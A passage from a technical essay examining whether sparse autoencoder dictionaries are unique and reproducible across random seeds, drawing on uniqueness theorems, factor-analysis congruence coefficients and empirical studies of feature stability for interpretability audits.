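Their argument for the spark condition is weaker. They appeal to a "round-trip property", which says that the encoder should exactly recover any k-sparse activations from the vector the decoder produces from them. This would imply the spark condition, because an encoder gives only one output for each vector. However, an ordinary SAE encoder cannot have this property when k is at least 2 and there are more features (F) than dimensions (d). For example, suppose the decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have activations of 2 and 5, which produce (5, 4). An encoder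 that takes the dot product of (5, 4) with each decoder vector gets 5 and 6.2, because the decoder vectors are not orthogonal. Other encoder weights could correct this pair, but correcting every pair would require the product of the encoder and decoder matrices, UD, to be the F × F identity matrix, which is impossible because the identity has rank F and UD has rank at most d. The spark condition may still hold for a trained dictionary, but not because of this property.

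### How much data the theorem needs

The required number of samples grows extremely fast. With 16 features and k = 3, C(16, 3) is 560, so the formula gives 3 × 560² = 940,800 samples. Hillar and Sommer also proved that, if the activations are drawn at random, (k + 1)/β · C(F, k) samples are enough with probability 1 − β. Garfinkle and Hillar later reduced the count for well-chosen activations to F(k − 1) · C(F, k) + F.

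| Result | 16 features, k = 3 | 16,384 features, k = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer, chosen activations | 940,800 | about 10³⁶³ |
| Hillar and Sommer, random activations, 95% probability | 44,800 | about 10¹⁸⁴ |
| Garfinkle and Hillar, chosen activations | 17,936 | about 10¹⁸⁷ |

An SAE's training set has only about 10¹⁰ tokens. The theorem's sample counts are sufficient but not necessary, so a real dictionary might be unique with far less data, though the theorem does not guarantee it.

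The combinations in the data matter as well as their number. Garfinkle and Hillar require, among other things, that each feature be the only one common to all the combinations in which it appears (they don't require every combination of k features to occur). Language probably breaks this rule often. Suppose a model has an "animal" feature with direction (1, 0) and a "dog" feature with direction (0, 1), and that "dog" is never active without "animal". If both features have activation 1 on text about dogs, the model's activation there is (1, 1), and on text about other animals it is (1, 0). Another dictionary can replace the "dog" direction with (1, 1), rescaled to length 1. This incorrect dictionary is sparser than the true one, because it reconstructs both activations perfectly with one active feature per token, while the true one needs two for dogs.

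### The other premises

The theorem's assumption of exact k-sparsity requires each of the language model's activations to be a combination of at most k directions from one fixed list. A TopK SAE uses at most k features on each token by design, but nobody has shown that the model's activations have the same limit. It would be surprising if the same maximum applied to a full stop and a difficult legal term.

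SAEs also never reach zero reconstruction error. Garfinkle and Hillar extended the theorem to noisy data, where the error in the recovered decoder vectors is at most a constant times the reconstruction error. This bound holds only if the reconstruction error is below a limit that depends on how close small groups of true decoder vectors are to being linearly dependent. We do not know the true vectors for a language model, so we cannot calculate the limit.

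Researchers do not know the right number of features. Garfinkle and Hillar's guarantee allows the learned dictionary to be too large, but each extra vector weakens it. If the data contain combinations in which each true feature appears r times, a learned dictionary with e extra vectors must still contain at least F − (r − 1)e of the F true features. With 16 true features and r = 3, four extra vectors reduce the guarantee from 16 features to 8, and eight extra vectors reduce it to none. With 16,384 true features and r = 64, a dictionary 1.6% too large has no guarantee left. The SAE may still find most of the true features, but only experiments could then show whether they appear in two runs.

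### A test with known features

*Position* tests the theory on artificial data, for which the true dictionary is known. Song and colleagues drew 16 random decoder vectors in eight dimensions and generated 50,000 samples, each a combination of three randomly chosen features with normally distributed activations. They trained TopK SAEs and standard SAEs, which use ReLU and an L1 penalty. Both kinds had the correct number of features, and the TopK SAEs also had the correct k. They paired the learned and true vectors one to one and averaged the cosines, ignoring sign. The average was 0.97 for the TopK SAEs and 0.63 for the standard SAEs.

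The TopK result is good evidence that training can find a unique dictionary when the premises hold. It is also close to what the theorem predicts, since 50,000 samples exceed the 44,800 in the table, although that figure assumes uniformly distributed activations. The standard SAE's score of 0.63 looks poor because it may not be far above what random vectors would score. In eight dimensions, the closest of 16 random directions to a given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.68, and one-to-one pairing lowers this somewhat.

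However, the comparison between the two designs may not be entirely fair. About half of the true activations were negative, and a ReLU cannot output negative values, so the standard SAE could not represent the data with 16 features. The TopK encoder in the paper's proof keeps signed values. If the experiment's encoder did too, part of its advantage came from handling signs rather than enforcing sparsity.

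Song and colleagues also tested SAEs with the wrong dictionary size, using eight active features per sample. When the SAE had 160 features and the true dictionary had 80, the score against the true dictionary was 0.95, but two runs scored only 0.77 against each other. Both runs had found nearly all the true features but used the spare capacity differently. A feature missing from a second run may therefore be one of these extras, even though the two runs agree on the true features. When the SAE had 80 features and the true dictionary had 800, the score against the true dictionary fell to 0.75 and the score between runs fell to 0.60.

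In another test, the team made some groups of true features much more common than others, as words are in natural text. The SAE divided its 80 features among the groups in proportion to their frequency raised to the power of about 1.4, so the common groups got more than their share. It also recovered those groups better. This matters for safety audits because the behaviours an auditor most wants to find may be rare. On a real language model, the same team's TopK SAEs scored about 0.80 between runs.

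### A unique optimum that training misses

Even if only one dictionary is best, training may not find it. Hillar and Sommer's result applies to any learning algorithm that reconstructs the data, but they leave open whether a given algorithm will do so.

Consider three true features, A, B and C, with one active on each token. A is at right angles to the other two, and B and C have a cosine of 0.5. Suppose that early in training an SAE with three features puts two of them on A and the third halfway between B and C. The third feature then captures 75% of the squared length of each B or C activation. Any small move lowers that average, and moving all the way to B would lower it to 62.5%, with 100% captured for B but only 25% for C. The two features on A gain nothing by moving slightly, because the third feature is still the best match for every B and C token. The SAE is therefore stuck at a local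 optimum. A run with a different seed might find the best dictionary, which has one feature each for A, B and C and zero error.

Psychologists encounter local optima when they rotate factors. Software usually searches for the varimax solution by making small improvements from a starting position. With two factors, the criterion is a constant plus a single cosine wave, as in the vocabulary example, so every peak is the same solution with the factors swapped or their signs reversed. With three or more factors, the search can stop at a lower peak. The standard precaution is to start from many random rotations and keep the solution with the highest score. An analyst can also look at solutions that score almost as well, since one may suggest a different interpretation of the factors.

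Using many random starts to guard against poor local optima takes much less compute in factor analysis than in SAE training. Rotating a small table of loadings again takes a fraction of a second, while each new SAE seed requires a full training run. Rotation also never changes the fit, so a poor local optimum does not harm it. In an SAE, a poor local optimum lowers reconstruction accuracy, so an auditor can at least discard runs with clearly higher loss. If several runs have almost the same loss but different features, the auditor can't use loss to choose between them, and the best dictionary may not be among them.

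### Using the network's own neurons

Some researchers propose to skip the dictionary and study the model's neurons directly. These are the hidden units of a language model's MLP blocks, which process each token separately between the attention steps. Each neuron computes a number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the model's running activations, much as an SAE feature adds its decoder vector. The model applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change what the model computes. An auditor who examines the same model twice finds the same neurons, because there is no dictionary to retrain with a different seed.

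In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers were mostly wrong to give up on neurons, which they had largely done because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The essay estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Many apparent mixtures extend one idea. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata notes that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as a single thing.

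In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model could predict the neurons' behaviour. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The team also found that some neurons combine unrelated meanings.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what neurons add to the model's output instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, although its inputs seem to mix computing with scripture.

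Neurons have a practical advantage when an auditor compares a model before and after further training, because they don't need to be matched by similarity. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original, and report that this helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. However, neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

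Neurons may not give a compact account of what a model is doing. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An SAE with 64 active features gives a far shorter but less accurate account.

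A fixed basis also does not settle what its elements mean. Two auditors will find the same neuron but may label it differently, depending on which texts they examine and how many of its weaker activations they include. The concept they are looking for may also not belong to any one neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent something related to the fact. If "deception" is spread across neurons in the same way, auditors still have to decide which neurons to group together, and two auditors could decide differently. The neurons also come from the language model's training, so a model trained from another seed may have different ones.

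## When two features count as the same

Unlike neurons, features have no fixed positions that two auditors could use to check whether they are looking at the same one. Feature 12 in one run may be feature 9,041 in another, and the only way to find out is to measure how similar they are. Psychologists had the same problem comparing factors from separate studies. Around 1950 they adopted the congruence coefficient, which is the same measure that most SAE papers call cosine similarity.

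### The congruence coefficient

Suppose two studies give the same tests to different people, and each study finds a factor. Call the loadings xᵢ in the first study and yᵢ in the second. The congruence coefficient is

φ = Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² × Σyᵢ²)

For example, four tests might have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1 in the first study and 0.7, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 in the second. The products are 0.56, 0.56, 0.30 and 0.02, which add up to 1.44. The squared loadings add up to 1.50 and 1.42, and the square root of 1.50 × 1.42 is 1.46. The coefficient is therefore 1.44 / 1.46, or 0.99.

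Abdi (*Congruence*, 2022) credits the formula to the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it an unadjusted correlation, and its present name to the psychometrician Ledyard Tucker. The formula gives the cosine of the angle between the two lists of loadings. An ordinary correlation is also a cosine, but the analyst first subtracts each list's average from its entries. SAE papers apply Burt's formula to decoder vectors and call the result cosine similarity. Since decoder vectors usually have length 1, the denominator is 1 and the cosine is the sum of the products.

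Multiplying every number in one list by the same positive amount does not change the coefficient. This is convenient for SAEs, because doubling a decoder vector and halving its activations leaves the reconstruction unchanged. But it can be misleading for factors. Pinneau and Newhouse (1964), in *Measures of Invariance and Comparability in Factor Analysis for Fixed Variables*, compared loadings of 0.01, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.04 with loadings of 0.91, 0.93, 0.92 and 0.94. The first factor explains less than 0.1% of the variance in its four tests and the second explains 86%, yet their congruence is 0.92.

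### Where the cutoffs came from

No value of the coefficient marks the point where two similar factors become the same factor, so psychologists have relied on rules of thumb. *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* (Lovik, Nassiri and colleagues, 2020) reports proposed cutoffs ranging from 0.80 to 0.95. In 1986 Paul Barrett asked for at least 0.80 and preferably more than 0.90, according to *How do I compare a pair of factor loadings?*, a help page on the statistics wiki of the CBU, a research unit in Cambridge.

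Two studies tried to set a better cutoff by asking people who use factor analysis. Haven and ten Berge arrived at 0.85 in 1977. Lorenzo-Seva and ten Berge repeated the exercise in 2006, comparing practitioners' judgments of how similar pairs of factors were with each pair's coefficient. They concluded that a coefficient of 0.85 to 0.94 means fair similarity and that two factors can count as equal if it is above 0.95. Lovik and colleagues note that use of the coefficient rose sharply after the 2006 paper, because a cutoff makes the decision easy.

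These cutoffs are based on when experts would interpret two factors the same way. Experts interpret a factor by reading the tests that load on it. Nobody can read the 768 entries of a decoder vector this way, so there is no obvious reason to apply the cutoffs to SAEs.

Another approach is to find out how high the coefficient goes by chance. Bruce Korth and Tucker published chance values from simulated data in 1975. Korth and Tucker (1979) explain in *Erratum for the Distribution of Chance Congruence Coefficients from Simulated Data* that these values apply only when a procedure has transformed two sets of factors to be as similar as possible. Chance produces lower values when an analyst compares two factors without transforming them.

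In *An Investigation of the Sampling Distribution of the Congruence Coefficient*, Broadbooks and Elmore (1983) simulated that simpler case with 10, 30 or 50 variables and 50, 100 or 200 people. When the true congruence was zero, the coefficient behaved much like an ordinary correlation, and its spread stayed the same or shrank as the number of variables grew. An analyst can therefore test whether two factors are related. But Broadbooks and Elmore repeat Korth's warning that a statistically significant coefficient does not show that two factors are identical. Lovik and colleagues cite 1990 work by Davenport in which values below 0.80 were statistically significant even though the factors were known to differ.

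### How the coefficient misleads

When most loadings are positive, as is usual for mental tests, the congruence coefficient is high almost regardless of the pattern. Pinneau and Newhouse give the example of loadings of 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 in one study and 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1 in another. The congruence coefficient is 0.70, although the ordinary correlation between the two lists is −0.80. If the second study ranked the loadings in exactly the opposite order to the first, the coefficient would still be 0.67.

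The CBU statistics Wiki's example has the same problem. It compares 14 loadings from a Russian version of a test with 14 from another version and gets a congruence of 0.95, at the border of "equal" on the 2006 scale. The ordinary correlation between the two lists is only 0.55. If the lists had the same averages and spreads but no correlation, their congruence would still be 0.89.

This inflation mostly doesn't affect decoder vectors, because their entries are both positive and negative. But it can still occur if all the vectors in a dictionary have a component along the same direction. If that component were 0.6, two otherwise unrelated features would have a cosine of 0.36. An auditor can check for this by averaging the cosines between different features in the same dictionary.

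Differences in sign cause the opposite error, making similar factors look different. In a tutorial, Stellenbosch University (2025) compares the Big Five personality factors of 919 men and 1,881 women. The factors come out in a different order in the two groups, and the two Extroversion factors have a congruence of −0.92. They are similar, but one runs from introverted to extroverted and the other from extroverted to introverted. Reversing one of them changes the congruence to 0.92.

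A single reversed question can cause a worse problem, which reversing the whole factor does not fix. If the second study in the four-test example above scored the first test backwards, that test's loading would become −0.7 and the congruence would drop from 0.99 to 0.22. Lovik and colleagues suggest replacing each product in the numerator with its absolute value, which restores the 0.99. That may suit questionnaires, but it would work poorly for decoder vectors, where the pattern of signs carries much of the information. With this change, two random vectors with many normally distributed entries would score about 0.64.

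Lovik and colleagues also tested how well the ordinary coefficient identifies factors that ought to be the same. They had Big Five questionnaires from 7,533 people in 4,460 families, and drew 1,000 subsamples with one person from each family. The subsamples overlapped heavily because 2,028 families had only one participant. Even so, 449 analyses returned the five factors in a different order from the first. Some correctly matched pairs had a congruence as low as 0.47, and the values for matching and non-matching factors overlapped, so no cutoff worked in every case. The team still suggests 0.95 if a researcher needs a cutoff.

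A congruence coefficient close to 1 shows only that the loadings are similar. In the Stellenbosch data, the congruence for Openness is 0.98, one of the highest of the five. But Guttman's index for the women's Openness factor is 0.40, so two sets of scores that fit the women's data equally well may correlate only 0.40 with each other.

### Pairing the features of two runs

An analyst also has to decide which factor to compare with which. Three factors have six possible orders and eight patterns of signs, which makes 48 arrangements, and five factors have 3,840. A dictionary of 16,384 features has too many arrangements to list.

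Pinneau and Newhouse proposed treating factor matching as an assignment problem, which means pairing the members of two sets one to one so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. Fast algorithms for such problems already existed in 1964. Pinneau and Newhouse measured mismatch by the variance of the differences between two factors' loadings, so two factors can match perfectly even when their loadings are far apart. In their own example, one factor has loadings near 0 and the other has loadings near 0.9, but the differences are all exactly 0.90, so the variance is zero.

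SAE researchers use the cosine instead, and pair features in one of two ways. Nearest-neighbour matching matches each feature in the first run to the feature in the second run with which it has the highest cosine, so several features can have the same match. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine.

Suppose two features from run A point at 0° and 50° in a plane, and two from run B point at 30° and 85°. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both of run A's features with the one at 30°, with cosines of 0.87 and 0.94, for an average of 0.90. It leaves the one at 85° unmatched. The Hungarian algorithm uses each feature once and maximises the total cosine. Pairing 50° with 30° would leave 0° with 85°, whose cosine is 0.09, so the algorithm pairs 0° with 30° and 50° with 85°, for an average of 0.84.

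In practice the choice makes little difference. Paulo and Belrose found that most features get the same partner either way, and that the share counted as common to both runs hardly changed. They prefer the Hungarian algorithm because under it a dictionary and a reshuffled copy count as having the same features, and no feature can be matched to more than one other.

### What an average hides

*Position* turns the one-to-one pairing into a single score, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries of F features each,

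PW-MCC = (1/F) Σ |cos(dᵢ, d′ᵢ)|

where dᵢ is a decoder vector from one run and d′ᵢ is its partner under the Hungarian algorithm. A score of 1 means that the two runs have the same dictionary, apart from order, scale and sign.

Ignoring the sign makes sense for a factor, as the Extroversion example shows, but less sense for a feature, because a feature's activation is never negative. Two opposite decoder vectors push the reconstruction in opposite directions, so they belong to different features. If one run found a feature for formal language and the other found only its opposite, for informal language, PW-MCC would count them as a perfect match.

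More seriously, very different pairs of dictionaries can have the same average cosine. Suppose that 80 of 100 features have a partner with a cosine of 0.97 and the other 20 have one with a cosine of 0.12. The average is 0.80, the same as if all 100 pairs had a cosine of 0.80. In the first case, an auditor can rely on most of the features and should distrust the rest. In the second, all the features have changed somewhat, and equally.

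Real dictionaries look more like the first case. Paulo and Belrose found two peaks in the distribution of cosines, one for features with a close counterpart and one for features whose partner was nearly unrelated. The cosines for the TopK SAEs in *Position* also varied widely around their average of about 0.80. In one pair of runs, about 83% of the matched features had cosines above 0.58, while 8% were below 0.34.

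Grouping features by how often they are active only partly helps an auditor tell whether a particular feature returned. Among the rarest features, the average cosine was 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.28, so the auditor still needs the cosine for that individual feature.

### What a cosine of 0.7 means

Counting shared features requires a cutoff for cosine similarity, usually 0.7. Paulo and Belrose run the Hungarian algorithm once on the decoder vectors and once on the encoder vectors (a feature's encoder vector is its row of the matrix U). They count a feature as shared only if it gets the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

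The 0.7 cutoff probably doesn't fall in a natural gap between the two peaks. Features with the same partner in both matchings had an average similarity of 0.72, and those with different partners averaged 0.33. The cutoff is close to the middle of the first group, so it probably excludes many features on which the encoder and decoder matchings agree.

A cosine of 0.7 is low by psychologists' standards, since their rules of thumb start at 0.80. However, those rules are for short lists of loadings. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. With ten tests, the standard deviation is 0.32, so a cosine of 0.7 is only about 2 standard deviations above chance. With the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2, the standard deviation is 0.036, so 0.7 is about 19 above chance.

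Matching also selects the closest of many vectors, which raises the cosine expected by chance. The closest of 16,384 random directions to a given decoder vector in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.14, still far below 0.7. Real decoder vectors are not spread evenly over all the dimensions, so the margin is smaller. If they were confined to 50 dimensions, 0.7 would be about 5 standard deviations above chance for a single comparison.

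The cosine between two feature vectors can be far above chance and still far from 1. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of 46°. Only 49% (0.7²) of one vector's squared length lies along the other, and the remaining 51% is at right angles to it.

Two features that each match a third at a cosine of 0.7 may not match each other. Suppose run A has a feature (1, 0, 0), run B has (0.7, 0.7, 0.14) and run C has (0, 1, 0). The feature in B matches both of the others at 0.7, but those two are at right angles. If two vectors each have a cosine of c with a third, their cosine with each other can be as low as 2c² − 1. Guttman's formula for factor indeterminacy is the same because the geometry is the same.

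| Cosine | Angle | Share of squared length in common | Lowest cosine between two features that both match a third | Standard deviations above chance, 10 dimensions | Standard deviations above chance, 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 46° | 49% | −0.02 | 2.2 | 19 |
| 0.85 | 32° | 72% | 0.45 | 2.7 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 90% | 0.81 | 3.0 | 26 |

A right angle between the features in A and C is the extreme case. If they differ from the feature in B in unrelated ways, their cosine with each other is about 0.49, so they still fail the 0.7 test even though each passes it against B. An auditor claiming that one feature appears in nine runs should therefore compare all 36 pairs of runs, because eight matches to a single starting run are weaker evidence.

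In a large model, a cosine threshold of 0.7 can rule out coincidence without showing that two features are the same. Raising the threshold to 0.95 makes identity more plausible but will reject some genuine matches, as it did with the Big Five. No single threshold is suitable for both purposes, so publishing the whole distribution of cosines, or at least the counts at several thresholds, is more informative.

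### Decoder vectors, encoder vectors, activations and descriptions

A feature has a decoder vector, an encoder vector, a record of the tokens on which it is active and, usually, a written description. Two features can agree on one of these and differ on another.

In the earlier example of dogs and animals, a rival dictionary replaced the true "dog" direction, (0, 1), with (1, 1) rescaled to length 1, so its "animal" feature is active only on text about animals other than dogs. The two dictionaries' "dog" features are active on exactly the same tokens, but their decoder vectors have a cosine of just 0.71. The two "animal" features have identical decoder vectors, but if 2% of tokens are about animals and half of those are about dogs, the two features' activations have a correlation of only 0.70.

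An auditor who compares decoder vectors would thus conclude that "animal" replicated perfectly and "dog" barely did, while one who compares activations would conclude the reverse. The right comparison depends on the purpose. Detecting a behaviour requires features that are active on the same tokens, while changing the model's behaviour by adding or removing a feature requires the same decoder vector.

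Encoder vectors help determine when features are active, but the cosine between two of them can be a poor guide to whether their features are active on the same inputs. The cosine weights every direction in activation space equally, while in real models activations vary far more along some directions than others. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated dimensions with variances of 100 and 1, and two encoder vectors are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Their cosine is −0.28, but their outputs, before the encoder sets the small ones to zero, have a correlation of 0.97 because nearly all the variation comes from the first dimension. However, Paulo and Belrose found that encoder and decoder cosines were strongly correlated in their SAEs, so such extreme disagreements may be uncommon.

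Pinneau and Newhouse's preferred measure avoids this difficulty. They apply the weights from both studies to the same people's test scores and correlate the two sets of factor scores. Using the same people is essential. If someone shuffled a table of results so that each person had another person's scores on all the tests, the correlations among the tests would not change. A new analysis would therefore return identical loadings, but each person's new factor scores would be unrelated to their old ones.

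For SAEs, the equivalent is to run both encoders on the same tokens and correlate their activations. The main obstacle is that some features are rarely active. Features in the rarest group in *Position* were active 0.1 to 2.4 times per million tokens, so ten million tokens would contain only about 1 to 24 examples of each.

For SAEs, written descriptions of features are the closest equivalent to the expert judgments behind the 2006 cutoffs. Paulo and Belrose show a pair with a similarity of 0.75 in which both features respond to percent signs, and a pair at 0.44 in which one responds to abbreviations in legal citations and the other to punctuation marks. These examples exaggerate the contrast because Paulo and Belrose chose pairs above 0.7 where both descriptions predicted the activations well, and pairs below 0.7 where one description did well and the other badly. Descriptions can also be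 too coarse to show whether two features are the same, since "punctuation marks" could fit dozens of different features.

*Position* reports a more systematic comparison, in which a language model wrote descriptions of matched features and rated how similar in meaning each pair of descriptions was, from 1 to 10. The average rating rose from 1.7 for the pairs with the lowest cosines to 4.1 for pairs with cosines between 0.34 and 0.58, and to 8.3 for the highest group. Features with a higher cosine therefore tend to be more similar in meaning. But the highest group covers all cosines from 0.58 to 1.00, so the ratings do not show whether features that match at 0.7 are as alike in meaning as features that match at 0.95.

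## How many features return when only the random seed changes

Paulo and Belrose trained their two Pythia 160M SAEs on the output of the model's sixth MLP block. Both SAEs had 32,768 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens. The two runs shared 42% of their features under a strict rule that requires the encoder and decoder matchings to agree.

Seven more seeds brought the total to nine SAEs, or 36 pairs to compare. On average, about 35% of a run's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. Across all nine dictionaries, that makes roughly 103,000 features that appeared in only one run, more than three times as many as a single dictionary holds.

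If every feature had the same 42% chance of returning in each new run, only 0.58⁸, or 1.3%, would be missing from all eight other runs. The actual figure was 35%, which means that features differ widely in how likely they are to return, with some returning almost every time and a large group almost never. Paulo and Belrose also found that the share of features appearing in only one run fell slowly as they added seeds. A curve that levels off above zero fitted this decline significantly better than one that falls to zero. Nine runs are not many to extrapolate from, but adding seeds may never be enough to match every feature.

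Agreement fell with larger dictionaries and higher k, and rose with longer training. It was nearly constant across the model's middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. The 30% figure for Llama 3 8B comes from SAEs with about 131,000 features. These SAEs had the same ratio of features to dimensions as the ones Paulo and Belrose compared on smaller models, so enlarging the dictionary in proportion to the model did not keep agreement constant.

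Many features that did not return were still easy to describe. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write a description of each feature, then tested how well the description separated 100 passages where the feature was active from 100 where it was not. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the features scored above 0.80. Features found in more runs scored higher on average, but a significant fraction of those found in only one run also scored well. A good description is therefore weak evidence that a feature will return. One run also probably misses many features that an auditor could understand, so we can learn little about the model from the absence of a "deception" feature in a second run.

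Common features return more often than rare ones. In the Pythia SAEs of *Position*, matched features that were active 2 to 54 times per million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.74. The average was 0.84 for those active 54 to 1,200 times, and 0.96 for the 33 most common features. But Paulo and Belrose also found a significant number of features that appeared in only one run and were active more often than features shared by all nine runs.

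### Studies that found more agreement

Earlier work on GPT-2 reported much higher agreement. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of features had a decoder cosine similarity above 0.7 with some feature in another SAE of the same size. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) also found that ordinary SAEs learn similar features under different seeds. Both teams used ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty.

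Paulo and Belrose suggest two reasons for the gap: the earlier dictionaries were smaller, and they used ReLU instead of TopK. Size does not convincingly explain the result of Braun and colleagues, whose SAEs started with 46,080 features, of which about 26,000 stayed active. The second reason has better support. When Paulo and Belrose compared designs on GPT-2, ReLU and Gated SAEs both had more overlap between seeds than TopK SAEs. Gated SAEs use a separate part of the encoder to decide whether a feature is active. Leask and colleagues also used a looser matching rule that ignored the encoder vectors.

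The training objective also affects how many features return. Braun and colleagues trained SAEs to preserve the language model's output instead of its activations, and these learned quite different features under different seeds. Apparently many sets of features can produce the same output. When they also penalised changes to the activations in later layers, the features became similar across seeds.

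The average cosine of about 0.80 in *Position* is harder to compare with a share of 42%, but the share can be roughly converted to an average cosine. At least 42% of Paulo and Belrose's features were in the group whose two matchings agreed. That group had an average cosine of 0.72 and the other features averaged 0.33, so the overall average must be between about 0.49 and 0.72. This is still below 0.80, so the choice of metric explains only part of the difference.

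The SAEs also differed. Song and colleagues used 16,384 features for Pythia, half as many as Paulo and Belrose, and their best k was 20, the smallest of the six values they tried. Small dictionaries and a small k both favour agreement. Song and colleagues also trained on the residual stream, the running activations to which each layer adds, rather than on an MLP's output. They used only 500 million tokens, though, which should have lowered agreement. They selected the settings for each type of SAE by how well its runs agreed, so 0.80 is the best result of a search, and a typical SAE would score lower.

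### Whether TopK or ReLU is more consistent

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) measured the same kind of average cosine for SAEs trained on DINOv2, a vision model. The last column below shows these results, next to those for the two language models from *Position*.

| SAE type | Pythia 160M | Gemma-2-2B | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
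| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 | not tested |

On the language models, a much larger share of features returns with TopK than with ReLU, but on the vision model the share is much smaller. More features return with ReLU in Paulo and Belrose's comparison on GPT-2, and also in Delisle and Tan's.

Dead features, which are never active, probably explain much of this conflict. A dead feature's decoder vector gets little useful training, so its best match in another run is barely better than chance, and this low score is included in the average. If live features averaged 0.80 and dead ones 0.12, a dictionary with 48% dead features would score 0.47, the same as the ReLU SAE on Pythia. Song and colleagues report that their ReLU SAEs had more dead and rarely active features than their TopK SAEs, and that these lowered the score. In the DINOv2 comparison, neither design had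 dead features and ReLU scored higher, but it explained 84% of the variance in the activations, against 90% for TopK.

The language model also matters, since Delisle and Tan found a large gap between the designs on GPT-2 but a much smaller one on Gemma. A fair test would compare the designs on several models, at equal sparsity and reconstruction error, and count only live features. Without such a test, an auditor has no good reason to trust features from TopK SAEs more than those from ReLU SAEs, or vice versa.

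### Predicting stability from a single run

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia 70M, using three seeds for each value of k. They call a feature stable if its nearest decoder vector in each of the other two runs has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it, and unstable if neither does. After training on a billion tokens, 64.2% of features were stable at k = 64, 55.7% at k = 128 and 3.4% at k = 256.

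At k = 256, 69% of the features were dead, but even among the live ones only about 16% were stable. Adjusting the 0.7 cutoff did not close the gap either. One possible reason, which the team did not test, comes from the uniqueness theorem. The spark condition requires at least 2k dimensions, and the activations have 512, so k = 256 is the largest value at which a unique sparse solution is possible.

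Training several SAEs is expensive, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from one run. They used six statistics for each feature:

- how often it is active;
- how strongly it is active;
- how much the reconstruction error rises without it;
- the length of its encoder vector;
- its encoder offset;
- its "neighbor crowding", the average cosine between its decoder vector and the ten nearest ones in the same dictionary.

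At k = 64 the combined predictor had an AUROC of 0.869, so it ranks a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Frequency alone scored 0.610. The test left out features that matched in only one of the other two runs or were active fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, so it excluded many of the cases an auditor would be least sure about.

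Crowding was the best single predictor of whether a feature returned, at 0.816. Crowded features returned more often, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. They had thought that every run would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave room for different solutions. They suggest that crowded regions may contain important concepts that take up many features in every run, while isolated features may arise by chance from the starting weights.

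The link between crowding and stability could have been a geometric artefact, since both depend on decoder cosines. To check, the team rotated one dictionary at random, which preserves every angle within it but destroys its relation to the other dictionary. No feature then had a match at 0.7, so they labelled the features with the closest matches as stable, keeping the original proportion of stable features. Crowding predicted these labels no better than chance.

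Crowded features probably do not pass the test just by matching neighbours of their true counterparts. When Lim and colleagues compared activations on the same tokens, stable features had a median correlation of 0.90 with their best match and at most 0.03 with their second-best. The correlation with the best match was 0.95 for the most crowded tenth of features and 0.87 for the most isolated tenth. This is good evidence that the matches are real, at least in the sense that the two features respond to the same text. It is also evidence against the explanation that unstable features lie in subspaces that do return, as Gerasimov and colleagues found.

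A predictor fitted on Pythia 70M worked almost as well on Pythia 160M and 410M as predictors fitted on those models. On GPT-2 it scored 0.414, worse than guessing, without rescaling, and 0.772 after the team rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's range. It also transferred poorly from an early stage of training to a late one. An auditor could use such a predictor to decide which features of a published SAE to distrust, if someone has fitted it on similar SAEs.

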